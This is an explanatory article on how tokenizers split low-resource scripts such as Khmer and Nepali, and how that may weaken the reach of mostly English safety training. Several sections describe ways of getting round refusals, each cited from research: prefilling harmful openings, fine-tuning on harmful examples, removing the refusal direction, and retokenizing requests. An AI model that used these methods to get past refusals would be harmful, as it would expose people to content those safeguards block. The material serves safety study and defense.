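# How tokenizer design affects the reach of safety training across languages and scripts

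## How text becomes tokens and where safety training meets them

Before a large language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which range from a single byte to a whole word or more. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model computes with these numbers and outputs more numbers, which the tokenizer converts back into text. Developers build the vocabulary from a sample of text before they train the model, and the sample is usually mostly English. As a result, an English sentence becomes a short sequence of mostly whole words, while its translation into Khmer or Amharic can become a sequence several times as long, made of fragments.

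Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and most of that training is in English as well. It carries over unevenly to other languages. The literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes that models are markedly easier to misuse in low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. Tokenizers often split these same languages into the smallest pieces, and some researchers suspect that this is part of the cause.

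### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) traces the method to a 1994 data-compression algorithm. BPE starts from small units and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a size the designer chose. In most recent tokenizers, the starting units are bytes. Only 256 byte values exist, so a vocabulary that includes them all can represent any text. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a Burmese or Khmer letter.

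As a toy example, suppose the tokenizer's training sample holds nine words, with "cat" appearing five times, "car" twice, "hat" once, and the Burmese syllable မာ ("ma", meaning hard) once. The syllable has two characters, a consonant and a vowel sign, and takes six bytes (E1 80 99 E1 80 AC in hexadecimal). The designer allows two merges.

| Stage | Most frequent pair | "cat" | "car" | မာ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
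| Start | c + a, 7 times | c·a·t | c·a·r | E1·80·99·E1·80·AC |
| After merge 1 | ca + t, 5 times | ca·t | ca·r | E1·80·99·E1·80·AC |
| After merge 2 | (budget spent) | cat | ca·r | E1·80·99·E1·80·AC |

The English word ends as one token and the Burmese syllable as six. In a third merge, "ca" + "r" and E1 + 80 would be tied, since each pair occurs twice. Merging the Burmese bytes would reduce the syllable to four tokens, but the new token would still not represent a letter, because 64 different characters begin with those two bytes.

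Real vocabularies hold 100,000 to 250,000 entries, chosen through the same competition for places. UTF-8 has room for 61,440 three-byte characters. Churchill and Skiena found 195 of them in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2, 3,639 in that of Meta's Llama 3 and 4,561 in that of GPT-4o. A three-byte character that is missing from a model's vocabulary takes more than one token to represent.

Some tokenizers start from characters and use bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary, which is called byte fallback. For a rare script, the result is much the same as starting from bytes. Older tokenizers without byte fallback replaced unknown text with a placeholder, which can make a token count misleadingly low. Churchill and Skiena report that T5, a Google model from 2019, needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, and they suppose that its vocabulary includes many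 Chinese characters. But they count only ten three-byte characters in that vocabulary, and Chinese characters take three bytes each. The tokenizer more likely replaced whole stretches of Chinese with a placeholder. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, guard against this problem by decoding every tokenized text and counting the missing characters.

To encode new text, a BPE tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies its merges in the order it learned them. The same text always yields the same sequence, called its canonical tokenization, but other sequences can decode to that text too. In the toy vocabulary, "cat", "ca·t" and "c·a·t" all spell "cat", though the tokenizer only produces the first. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. A real tokenizer has hundreds for the phrase "Hello, world".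 The alternatives never appear in a model's training, but the model still gives them some probability, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). Experimenters can exploit this through retokenization, which means giving the model a different valid token sequence for the same text.

### Fertility and token premium

Two measures describe how finely a tokenizer cuts a language. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

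fertility = tokens ÷ words

The token premium compares a text with its translation:

token premium = tokens in the translation ÷ tokens in the English original

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, depends on how words are defined, and no definition is fair to all languages. Most studies treat the text between two spaces as a word. Thai, Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so this method greatly overstates their fertility. If a tokenizer splits an unbroken Thai sentence of ten words into fifteen tokens, the fertility is 1.5 when counted by dictionary words, about the level of Spanish, but 15 when counted by spaces.

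Researchers handle scripts without spaces between words in different ways. Regmi and colleagues leave fertility undefined for these scripts and give tokens per 100 characters. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) counts characters in Chinese and space-separated words everywhere else, so its Chinese figure is in a different unit from the rest. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, define fertility per space-separated word for all 38 of their languages. These include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, whose lack of spaces between words inflates their values regardless of the tokenizer. Fertility is also hard to compare across languages that do use spaces, because one word can carry the meaning of a whole sentence. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, cite an Eastern Canadian Inuktitut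 word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus", and they do not use fertility.

The token premium does not depend on word counts, provided that the texts are translations of each other. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, recommends counting tokens per line of a parallel corpus because each line has the same content in every language. But researchers use the term for different quantities. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, divides one language's fertility by another's, which makes the result depend on word counts again. A language that uses fewer words per sentence than English then gets a higher premium than its token count warrants. Amharic seems to be such a case. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k, Somide's ratio for Amharic is 7.36, while Churchill and Skiena got 5.91 by dividing token counts sentence by sentence, using the same tokenizer and a neighbouring part of the same corpus.

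### How large the differences are

The most recent broad measurement comes from Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, who ran 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations through the tokenizers of current models. On the six tokenizers open to inspection he covered 124 translations. The median one needs 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as the English, depending on the tokenizer. A selection of his premiums:

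| Language | o200k (OpenAI) | Llama 3 (Meta) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | DeepSeek V3/V4 | Gemma 3 (Google) | Tekken (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
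| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Languages differ as much in how widely their token premium varies across tokenizers as in how high it is. Wolof, which is written in Latin letters, has about the same premium with every tokenizer. Khmer's premium varies by a factor of six and is highest with Tekken, the tokenizer that gives French its lowest premium. The premium therefore depends on both the language and the tokenizer, and a study that reports one figure per language averages out important differences between tokenizers.

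Part of any premium comes from the length of the text rather than the tokenizer. Serval splits the French figure into two factors: the French text has 1.18 times as many characters as the English, and each character takes 1.11 to 1.33 times as many tokens. The premium also doesn't show how finely a tokenizer splits English itself. The tokenizer of Anthropic's current Claude models produces about 84,000 tokens for the English sentences, while the other tokenizers produce 52,000 to 54,000, yet its French premium of 1.45 looks ordinary.

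Somide found a median ratio of 1.88 for African languages with o200k, but 8.92 for N'Ko, a West African script. Google's newer Gemma 4 tokenizer cuts the Amharic figure from 7.36 to 2.47 but leaves N'Ko at 8.73, presumably because its vocabulary still has almost no entries in that script. For European languages, which put spaces between words, *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports an average fertility of 1.23 for English and about 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. Greek alone ranges from 2.29 with Llama 4 to 5.73 with Qwen3. The result depends on how many vocabulary entries go to a script, so a bigger vocabulary does not guarantee fewer tokens per word. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have about 128,000 entries, but they average 3.6 and 5.4 tokens per word on twelve Ukrainian legal terms.

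Replacing the vocabulary with raw bytes would not equalize text lengths across languages either, because UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. According to figures quoted by Arnett and colleagues, the same content takes 3.51 times as many bytes in Burmese as in English, and 3.94 times as many in Shan, another language of Myanmar.

### Vowel signs and the limits of more data

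Regmi and colleagues built a tokenizer for English and Nepali that produced about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word, and adding more Nepali text did not change that number. They had started from the usual explanation for high fertility, which is that a tokenizer learns few merges for a language when it has little text in that language.

The cause was a rule that most tokenizers apply before BPE begins. It cuts the text into word-like chunks, and no merge may cross a cut. Many models inherit GPT-2's version of the rule, which treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Nepali, like most languages of India and mainland Southeast Asia, uses an abugida, a script that writes most vowels as marks attached to a consonant. Unicode classes those marks separately from letters, so the rule cuts at every vowel sign. The word *nepālī* has six characters, three of them marks, and is split into six chunks. The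 Burmese syllable in the toy example would be split into two, and it could never become one token, however much Burmese text the tokenizer was trained on.

A merge only joins tokens within the same chunk, so a text cannot have fewer tokens than chunks, whatever the vocabulary size or training sample. For Nepali, the letters-only rule results in a minimum average of 4.67 tokens per word. A rule that also allows marks lowers that minimum to 1.14.

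To test the prediction, Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule, each with 65,536 entries and 2,000 megabytes of training text. As the Nepali share of the text rose from 5% to 95%, fertility fell from 4.84 to 4.76 under the letters-only rule and from 1.97 to 1.47 under the corrected rule. Pairs for Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Malayalam gave similar results, with every letters-only tokenizer within 2.2% of its floor. On a parallel corpus, the letters-only rule increased the number of chunks in all 17 abugidas examined, by factors ranging from 1.47 for Tibetan to 9.02 for Thai. It had no effect on Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese script. Ordinary Arabic and Hebrew text is mostly unaffected because modern prose omits the vowel marks. When the marks were restored, a sample sentence in each language broke into more than six times as many chunks.

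The letters-only rule is still common, used by 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's o200k tokenizer doesn't use it, so a fix already exists. But the fix is not enough on its own. DeepSeek V3 has the better rule and still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of Devanagari, the Nepali script, in its training text. Llama 3 has the letters-only rule but uses 3.76, which is below the computed floor. That floor is exact only for the rule it was computed from, and Llama 3 most likely gets below it because its version lets a chunk begin with one non-letter, so a vowel sign can join the letters after it.

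Regmi and colleagues also trained three 268-million-parameter language models. With the same number of training tokens, the model with the corrected tokenizer predicted unseen Nepali 4.43% better than the model with the old one, by a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. Some of that gain came from training on more text, since the corrected tokenizer's tokens were larger. A third model used the old tokenizer but trained on as much text as the corrected model, with 1.59 times the computing power. It still did 0.65% worse, though this is a small difference from a single run. None of the three models had safety training.

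Even without this fault, equal amounts of data do not produce equal token counts. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers for 97 languages, with 300 megabytes of text per language and matched vocabulary sizes, and token counts still differed widely between languages. Training on translations of the same text changed the counts by about 1%. Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language and allowing merges across spaces each narrowed the differences considerably. Fertility thus reflects the script, the grammar and some engineering defaults as well as the amount of training text.

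### Safety training and the refusal direction

Developers train a chat model in stages, all on the tokenizer's output. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. In instruction tuning, it then trains on examples of requests with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred ones more probable, often with a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for moving too far from the earlier model. Safety training is part of the last two stages. The instruction examples include harmful requests with refusals as the right answers, and the preference data includes comparisons in which the refusal is preferred.

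The vocabulary stays fixed during safety training. An English safety example trains the model on English tokens, so it makes the model safer on Khmer requests only to the extent that the two languages share representations in the model's inner layers.

Researchers can observe part of this. At each layer, for each token, the model holds a long list of numbers, its activations. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, record the activations at one fixed position for 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, average each group, and subtract:

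refusal direction = average over requests to refuse − average over harmless requests

Adding the direction to the activations makes the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and removing it suppresses refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding directions has a strong effect in Llama models and a weaker one in Gemma.

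A single direction is a good gauge of whether a model is about to refuse, but it leaves out much of what refusal involves. According to *Minionese* (2026), the idea of a single refusal direction came from experiments in English in 2024, and later work found whole families of directions that can control refusal. Joad and colleagues computed one for each of eleven test sets, covering refusals on grounds of safety, missing information or lack of ability. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet adding any of the eleven raised refusals in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

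Another result in the *Minionese* account, from 2025, bears more closely on tokenizers. Researchers separated a harmfulness direction, measured at the user's instruction, from the refusal direction, measured at the tokens that follow it. Those later tokens belong to the chat format and are the same in every language, while the instruction's tokens vary. Splitting the instruction into many small tokens could therefore interfere with how the model assembles the meaning of a request, but leave processing at the later tokens intact. Shah and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis, that safety training may fail to trigger a refusal when a harmful idea is only loosely connected across many fragments. A competing hypothesis fits most of the same facts.

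### Fertility and data vary together

The competing hypothesis is that the model was trained on too little text in the language. When a language has little text online, few of its words enter the tokenizer's vocabulary, so fertility rises. The model also learns the language less well in pretraining, and there are fewer people and sources from which to build safety data. These disadvantages share a cause, so fertility would correlate with unsafe answers even if it did not contribute to them.

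*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) calls open multilingual safety data scarce, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as relying heavily on English-centred datasets. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, one language at a time. They found that material described by its makers as native-authored was often machine-translated from English. They found no natively written Hausa or Swahili material on self-harm or sexual content. In one project that used the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili, the Swahili passed the project's own quality threshold but part of the Hausa did not. Counting examples per language would not reveal any of these problems, so statistically controlling for the amount of data can leave much of the difference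 between languages in place.

Some languages have similar fertility but very different amounts of data. Hausa has the least safety data in that audit, yet Somide reports 1.64 tokens per word for it with o200k, close to the 1.67 that Ovcharov reports for Italian. Wolof and Hindi have the same premium under o200k, though Hindi has far more text. If fertility were the main cause of weak refusals, models should refuse about as reliably in Hausa as in Italian, whereas they should do much worse in Hausa if the main cause were a lack of data.

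Comparing one language across several finished models doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Relative to English, Gemma 3's tokenizer splits Khmer into about a sixth as many tokens as Mistral's Tekken does, but Google and Mistral also used different training text and different safety training. Isolating the effect requires an experiment that either keeps one model and changes only the tokens it receives, or trains several models that differ only in their tokenizers.

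## Theory: how token count enters the training objective

If a language's token count affects safety training directly, it has to do so through the numerical objective that guides the training. In the standard form, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

This is the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward is a score for the whole response, produced by a separate model trained on human preferences. The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from it.

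A response's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the responses the trained model produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a response whose probability has doubled has a log-ratio of 0.69 nats. This definition does not refer to tokens. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) states it for strings over any alphabet, so it applies to texts as well as to token sequences.

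### The chain rule

A language model produces a response one token at a time, so the response's probability is a product:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The same holds for the reference model, q. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log [p(y) / q(y)] = Σₜ log [p(yₜ | earlier tokens) / q(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

Now average both sides over responses drawn from p. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two models. On the right, once the earlier tokens are fixed, the average of each term over the possible next tokens is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The result is the chain rule:

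KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ average over earlier tokens of KL(next token under p ‖ next token under q)

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives it line by line for sequences of fixed length. For responses of varying length, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) adds that the probabilities must include the end of the response.

The equation applies to token sequences. It also holds for texts if both models put all their probability on canonical sequences, because each text then has the same probability as its single canonical sequence. In that case, the total depends only on the two distributions over texts, and the tokenizer only determines how the total is divided among positions.

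Suppose training raises the probability of a one-word refusal from 0.1 to 0.8, and the tokenizer splits the word into three pieces.

| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the trained model | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Log-ratio (nats) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 2.08 |

A tokenizer with the whole word in its vocabulary would give a single log-ratio of 2.08 nats. The third piece adds nothing, since both models assign it a probability of 1.

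Because real models put a little probability on non-canonical sequences, the KL divergence over token sequences equals the divergence over texts plus a term for how differently the two models distribute probability among each text's possible tokenizations. That term is never negative, consistent with the general rule in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) that merging outcomes cannot increase KL divergence. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, show that a similar gap in the training loss vanishes as a model concentrates on canonical sequences, which trained models approximately do. When only the second distribution puts probability on non-canonical sequences, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* gives the increase in divergence as −log Z, where Z is the share of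 that distribution's probability on canonical sequences. If Z is 0.99, the increase is 0.01 nats. The non-canonical share could be larger for long runs of fragments, which have more alternative tokenizations.

### Does finer cutting raise the total penalty?

For a fixed pair of distributions over texts, splitting a word into more subwords does not change the total KL penalty. By the chain rule, the extra subwords add terms to the sum, but the terms are smaller on average and the total stays the same. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) instead lists a higher total penalty for such words among the pitfalls of tokenization.

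Many training programs estimate the penalty by adding up the log-ratios of the tokens the model produced. This sum equals the log-ratio of the whole text, so it is also unchanged for each individual response, however the text is split into tokens. Amini and colleagues propose a less noisy estimate, which computes the exact KL divergence at each step along a sampled response. How the text is split can change this estimate for a single response, but not its average.

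*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument in studying how models learn to check their own answers. It divides a response into long passages of reasoning and short decisions to stop or try again. A passage of several hundred tokens contributes several hundred terms to the penalty and a decision contributes one, so the paper concludes that the penalty restrains reasoning far more than decisions. The reasoning passages are longer because they contain more text, so the chain rule doesn't contradict this conclusion. But the sum also depends on the size of each term, so the conclusion holds only if the divergence is roughly similar at most tokens. In safety training, at least, it is very uneven.

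A weaker form of Roitman's claim could still be true. Two models with different tokenizers will not end up with the same distributions over texts after training. If training disturbs every next-token distribution by about the same amount, say as a side effect of unrelated updates, a text of 100 tokens accumulates about five times the divergence of a text of 20. Testing whether this happens would require models that differ only in their tokenizers and a measurement of divergence over whole texts.

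The sums also include only response tokens. Every term is conditioned on the prompt, but Wolf and colleagues prove that retokenizing the prompt alone leaves the training optimum unchanged. The length of a harmful request in Khmer therefore adds nothing to the penalty. If all the safety examples have English responses, the objective contains no Khmer response tokens, so Khmer's token count cannot affect it. The effects derived below occur only when safety training includes responses in the language concerned.

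### Summed and averaged penalties

Many training programs don't use the plain sum over tokens. For example, a response's log-probability might change by 12 nats in total, with β set to 0.1. One tokenizer might cut that response into 20 tokens and another into 100.

| | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total divergence | 12 nats | 12 nats |
| Average per token | 0.60 nats | 0.12 nats |
| Summed penalty | 1.2 | 1.2 |
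| Averaged penalty | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| Divergence that gives an averaged penalty of 0.060 | 12 nats | 60 nats |

Under the summed penalty, how the response is split into tokens makes no difference. Under the averaged penalty, a response split into 100 tokens incurs a fifth of the penalty it would if split into 20, so the model can move five times as far from the reference before the penalties are equal. Splitting text into more tokens therefore weakens the restraint, which is the opposite of what Roitman describes.

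*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), on training models to answer in other languages from English evidence, recommends averaging the divergence penalty over the tokens in a response. It argues that a summed penalty acts with strength β times the length of the response and so favours short outputs. That is right if divergence per token stays about the same as responses grow, as it might when longer answers contain more content. But when the same answer is split into more tokens, the total divergence stays the same and the average per token falls. Averaging therefore removes a bias between short and long answers but weakens the penalty in languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens, which matters most in multilingual training.

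A weaker restraint could improve or reduce safety. It lets the model learn new refusals more freely, but it also makes it easier for other training to erode refusals the model already had.

### Clipping, discounting, batches and length caps

Clipping also works per token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, compares each token's probability before and after an update. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the objective. If the probability of every token in a 20-token response rises by the full 20%, the probability of the whole response grows by a factor of 38, or 3.6 nats. If the same response is split into 100 tokens, the growth is 18.2 nats. Few responses would come near that limit, because a token's probability can't rise by 20% if it is already 0.95. The effect of splitting text into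 more tokens therefore depends on how the change is spread across them. Zhao and colleagues leave clipping out of their proofs to keep them tractable, so their results don't settle this question.

Some reinforcement learning methods also discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 20-token response is worth 82% of what it would be worth at the first token, and a reward at the end of a 100-token response is worth 37%. For this reason, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* excludes discounts that depend on length from its equivalence result. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a discount of 1, which removes the problem.

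A training program has to weight the responses it combines into a batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three ways to do this and notes that averaging over all tokens in the batch gives longer sequences proportionally more influence. *EviRover* (2026) objects to that average when training agents, because an agent that repeats searches or makes failed attempts produces more tokens and so gets a larger update. A tokenizer that splits text more finely differs in that it produces more tokens for the same content. The table below, which follows from the chain rule, shows the weight on the log-probability of each text in a batch of two responses with the same content.

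| Averaging rule | Response in 20 tokens | Response in 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Within each response, then over responses | 1/40 | 1/200 |
| Over all tokens in the batch | 1/120 | 1/120 |
| Division by a fixed maximum of 100 tokens, then over responses | 1/200 | 1/200 |

Averaging the loss within each response gives the more finely tokenized text a fifth of the other text's weight, while averaging over all tokens weights the two equally. Developers who plan the training mixture by token count also underrepresent languages that need more tokens. If a language needs five times as many tokens as English, a 10% share of the tokens holds only about 2% of the content.

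Length limits penalize finely cut text directly. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, gives a successful run of n tokens the full reward up to a free allowance N and

1 − α × ln(n / N)

beyond it, where α sets the strength of the penalty. If an English response exactly uses up the allowance, the same content in five times as many tokens loses 1.6α. A hard cap is harsher still. At Tekken's Khmer premium of 14.32, a cap of 1,000 tokens leaves room for a Khmer text whose English version takes 70. Such limits could even favour refusals in Khmer, if refusals are shorter than full answers.

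### Length in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Zeng and colleagues set out the derivation. Under the RLHF objective, the best possible model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives β times the response's log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, which leaves the loss

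−log σ( β × [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Models trained with DPO tend to become wordy. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trace part of this to the loss itself. Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer preferred response can build up a larger difference without being better. To demonstrate this, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs from one preference dataset, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and found that length skewed the rewards. Pairs selected this way may differ in more than length. Their argument also concerns longer texts, not the same text split into more tokens. Splitting both responses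 more finely changes neither log-ratio, so the standard DPO loss depends on the tokenizer no more than the summed penalty does.

Several proposed corrections to DPO depend on response length. The simplest divides each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes this as LN-DPO, and *Limite 1B* (2026) reports using it to train a model, with a β of 5. R-DPO instead adds a term for the difference in length. Lu and colleagues propose SamPO, which randomly samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one has and adds up only those tokens' log-ratios.

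These corrections have a mixed record even within a single language. Lu and colleagues report gains of 5% to 12% over DPO for SamPO. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested SamPO on preferences from human annotators, where DPO made answers 96 tokens longer in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 68 tokens longer in an 8-billion-parameter model. SamPO made them longer still. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the increase but overcorrected, so the model came to prefer the shorter response. According to *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), dividing by length in effect lowers β, which significantly reduced scores on two chat-quality benchmarks in its experiments.

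If dividing by length lowers β, the reduction is largest for languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. Suppose the log-ratios of a pair differ by 12 nats and the two responses are equally long. With the β of *Limite 1B*, the value inside σ is 3.0 if each response has 20 tokens and 0.6 if each has 100. The loss is 0.05 for the 20-token pair and 0.44 for the 100-token pair, so training keeps pushing the 100-token pair apart long after it has nearly finished with the 20-token pair. At the start of training, the 20-token pair separates faster, because each nat of change in the 100-token pair reduces the loss by only a fifth as much.

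The problem is worse when the two responses in a pair are in different languages. A developer might pair a preferred English refusal of 20 tokens with a harmful Khmer answer of 100 tokens. Standard DPO counts both log-ratios in full. SamPO draws 20 tokens from each response, so on average it counts only a fifth of the Khmer log-ratio, which removes most of the pressure against the harmful answer. Lu and colleagues trained on English preference data, so their results don't show how large these effects are.

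### Safety training and the first few response tokens

The chain rule allows any division of the total among positions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a very uneven division when they compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They used 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer from another model, and computed the KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token distributions at every position in the answer. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

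They concluded that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" on those tokens. Their measurement supports this only indirectly, because they measured KL along harmful answers, while the training penalty averages over the model's own responses, which would mostly be refusals here. The measurement does show that once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would.

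Other experiments in the same work support that reading. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with a short refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. When they started the Llama chat model's responses with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens it did so in 57.0%.

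They then tried to deepen the safety training with 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, and the 42.1% rate fell to 2.8%. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a strong constraint on the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

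In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for particular vocabulary entries instead of positions. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on harmful questions and ranked every token by how much more probable the tuned model made it. The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Raising the scores of the top 50 at each step cut the share of successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, while blocking them raised it to 41.5%. Using random tokens instead made little difference, though most random tokens are so improbable that raising their scores would rarely change the output. The modest effect of blocking suggests that the model can refuse in other words.

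All ten entries are English words, pieces of English words or punctuation. A script that the tokenizer splits into bytes may have no equivalent list, because the same fragment occurs in many unrelated words and a refusal is recognizable only from a sequence of fragments.

### Five tokens in a finely cut script

In English, "I cannot help with that" fits in five tokens. The Khmer word for "I", ខ្ញុំ, has five characters of three bytes each. A tokenizer that falls back to bytes turns it into fifteen tokens, so the first five cover only one character and part of the next. After five tokens, the model has not finished its first word or committed to a refusal. Tokenizers with more Khmer in their vocabularies need fewer tokens, but Tekken probably comes close to one token per byte.

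The consequences for safety depend on why the changes concentrate at the start. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives the concentration from where a response's harmfulness is decided. Young gives each complete response a harm score and tracks how the expected score changes with each token. The variance of that change is the token's harm information, and these variances add up to the total variance of harm. Young proves that the training signal at a position is zero when its harm information is zero. He also proves that the KL divergence at a position is at most proportional to its harm information when safety pressure is weak and the model's form meets certain assumptions.

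The fifth token has no special role in this account. Harm information adds up, so splitting a word into fifteen tokens divides the word's information among them without changing the total. Training on Khmer responses would then change more tokens, but only up to the same point in the text. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the signal distinguishing preferred responses is also often concentrated in early tokens, which fits an explanation based on content.

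*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction and because the signal reaches them through shorter chains of dependence. If position determines signal strength, the strongest changes from safety training could fall within the first word of a Khmer response, and the model would be more likely to depart from a refusal after that word.

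Two newer training methods provide some evidence against the idea that safety training changes a model at a fixed position in its output. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses a conversation before making a decision, and the divergence between its safety-trained and untrained versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts. The position of the changes therefore depends on the training, and in *ShallowDefend* they are concentrated near the decision, as Young's account would suggest.

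Measuring the divergence along translations of the same answers, in languages with very different token premiums, would distinguish between the two explanations. Qi and colleagues did not compare languages, and no one seems to have published a repeat of their measurement that does. So far, the consequence for scripts that tokenizers split into many tokens has only been inferred from English results.

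A safeguard defined by a fixed number of tokens covers less text in languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. A constraint on the first five tokens covers an English refusal but perhaps only two Khmer characters. To extend safety training deeper into the response, Qi and colleagues used harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. With the Tekken tokenizer, 100 tokens of Khmer express as much as seven tokens of English.

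The deduction fails if the model answers a Khmer request with an English refusal, because the first response tokens are then the ones that English safety training changed. The Khmer script affects only how the model processes the request. Much the same is true of a model that reasons in English before it answers. A study of early response tokens across languages would therefore have to record the language of both the prompt and the refusal.

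## Refusal experiments that change token boundaries and keep the text

The tokens of a request don't count toward the training loss, but the model receives the request only as tokens, so how the tokenizer splits it could still affect whether the model refuses. Retokenization experiments test this by giving the same model the same text split into different tokens, so a lack of training data in the language cannot explain a difference in refusals.

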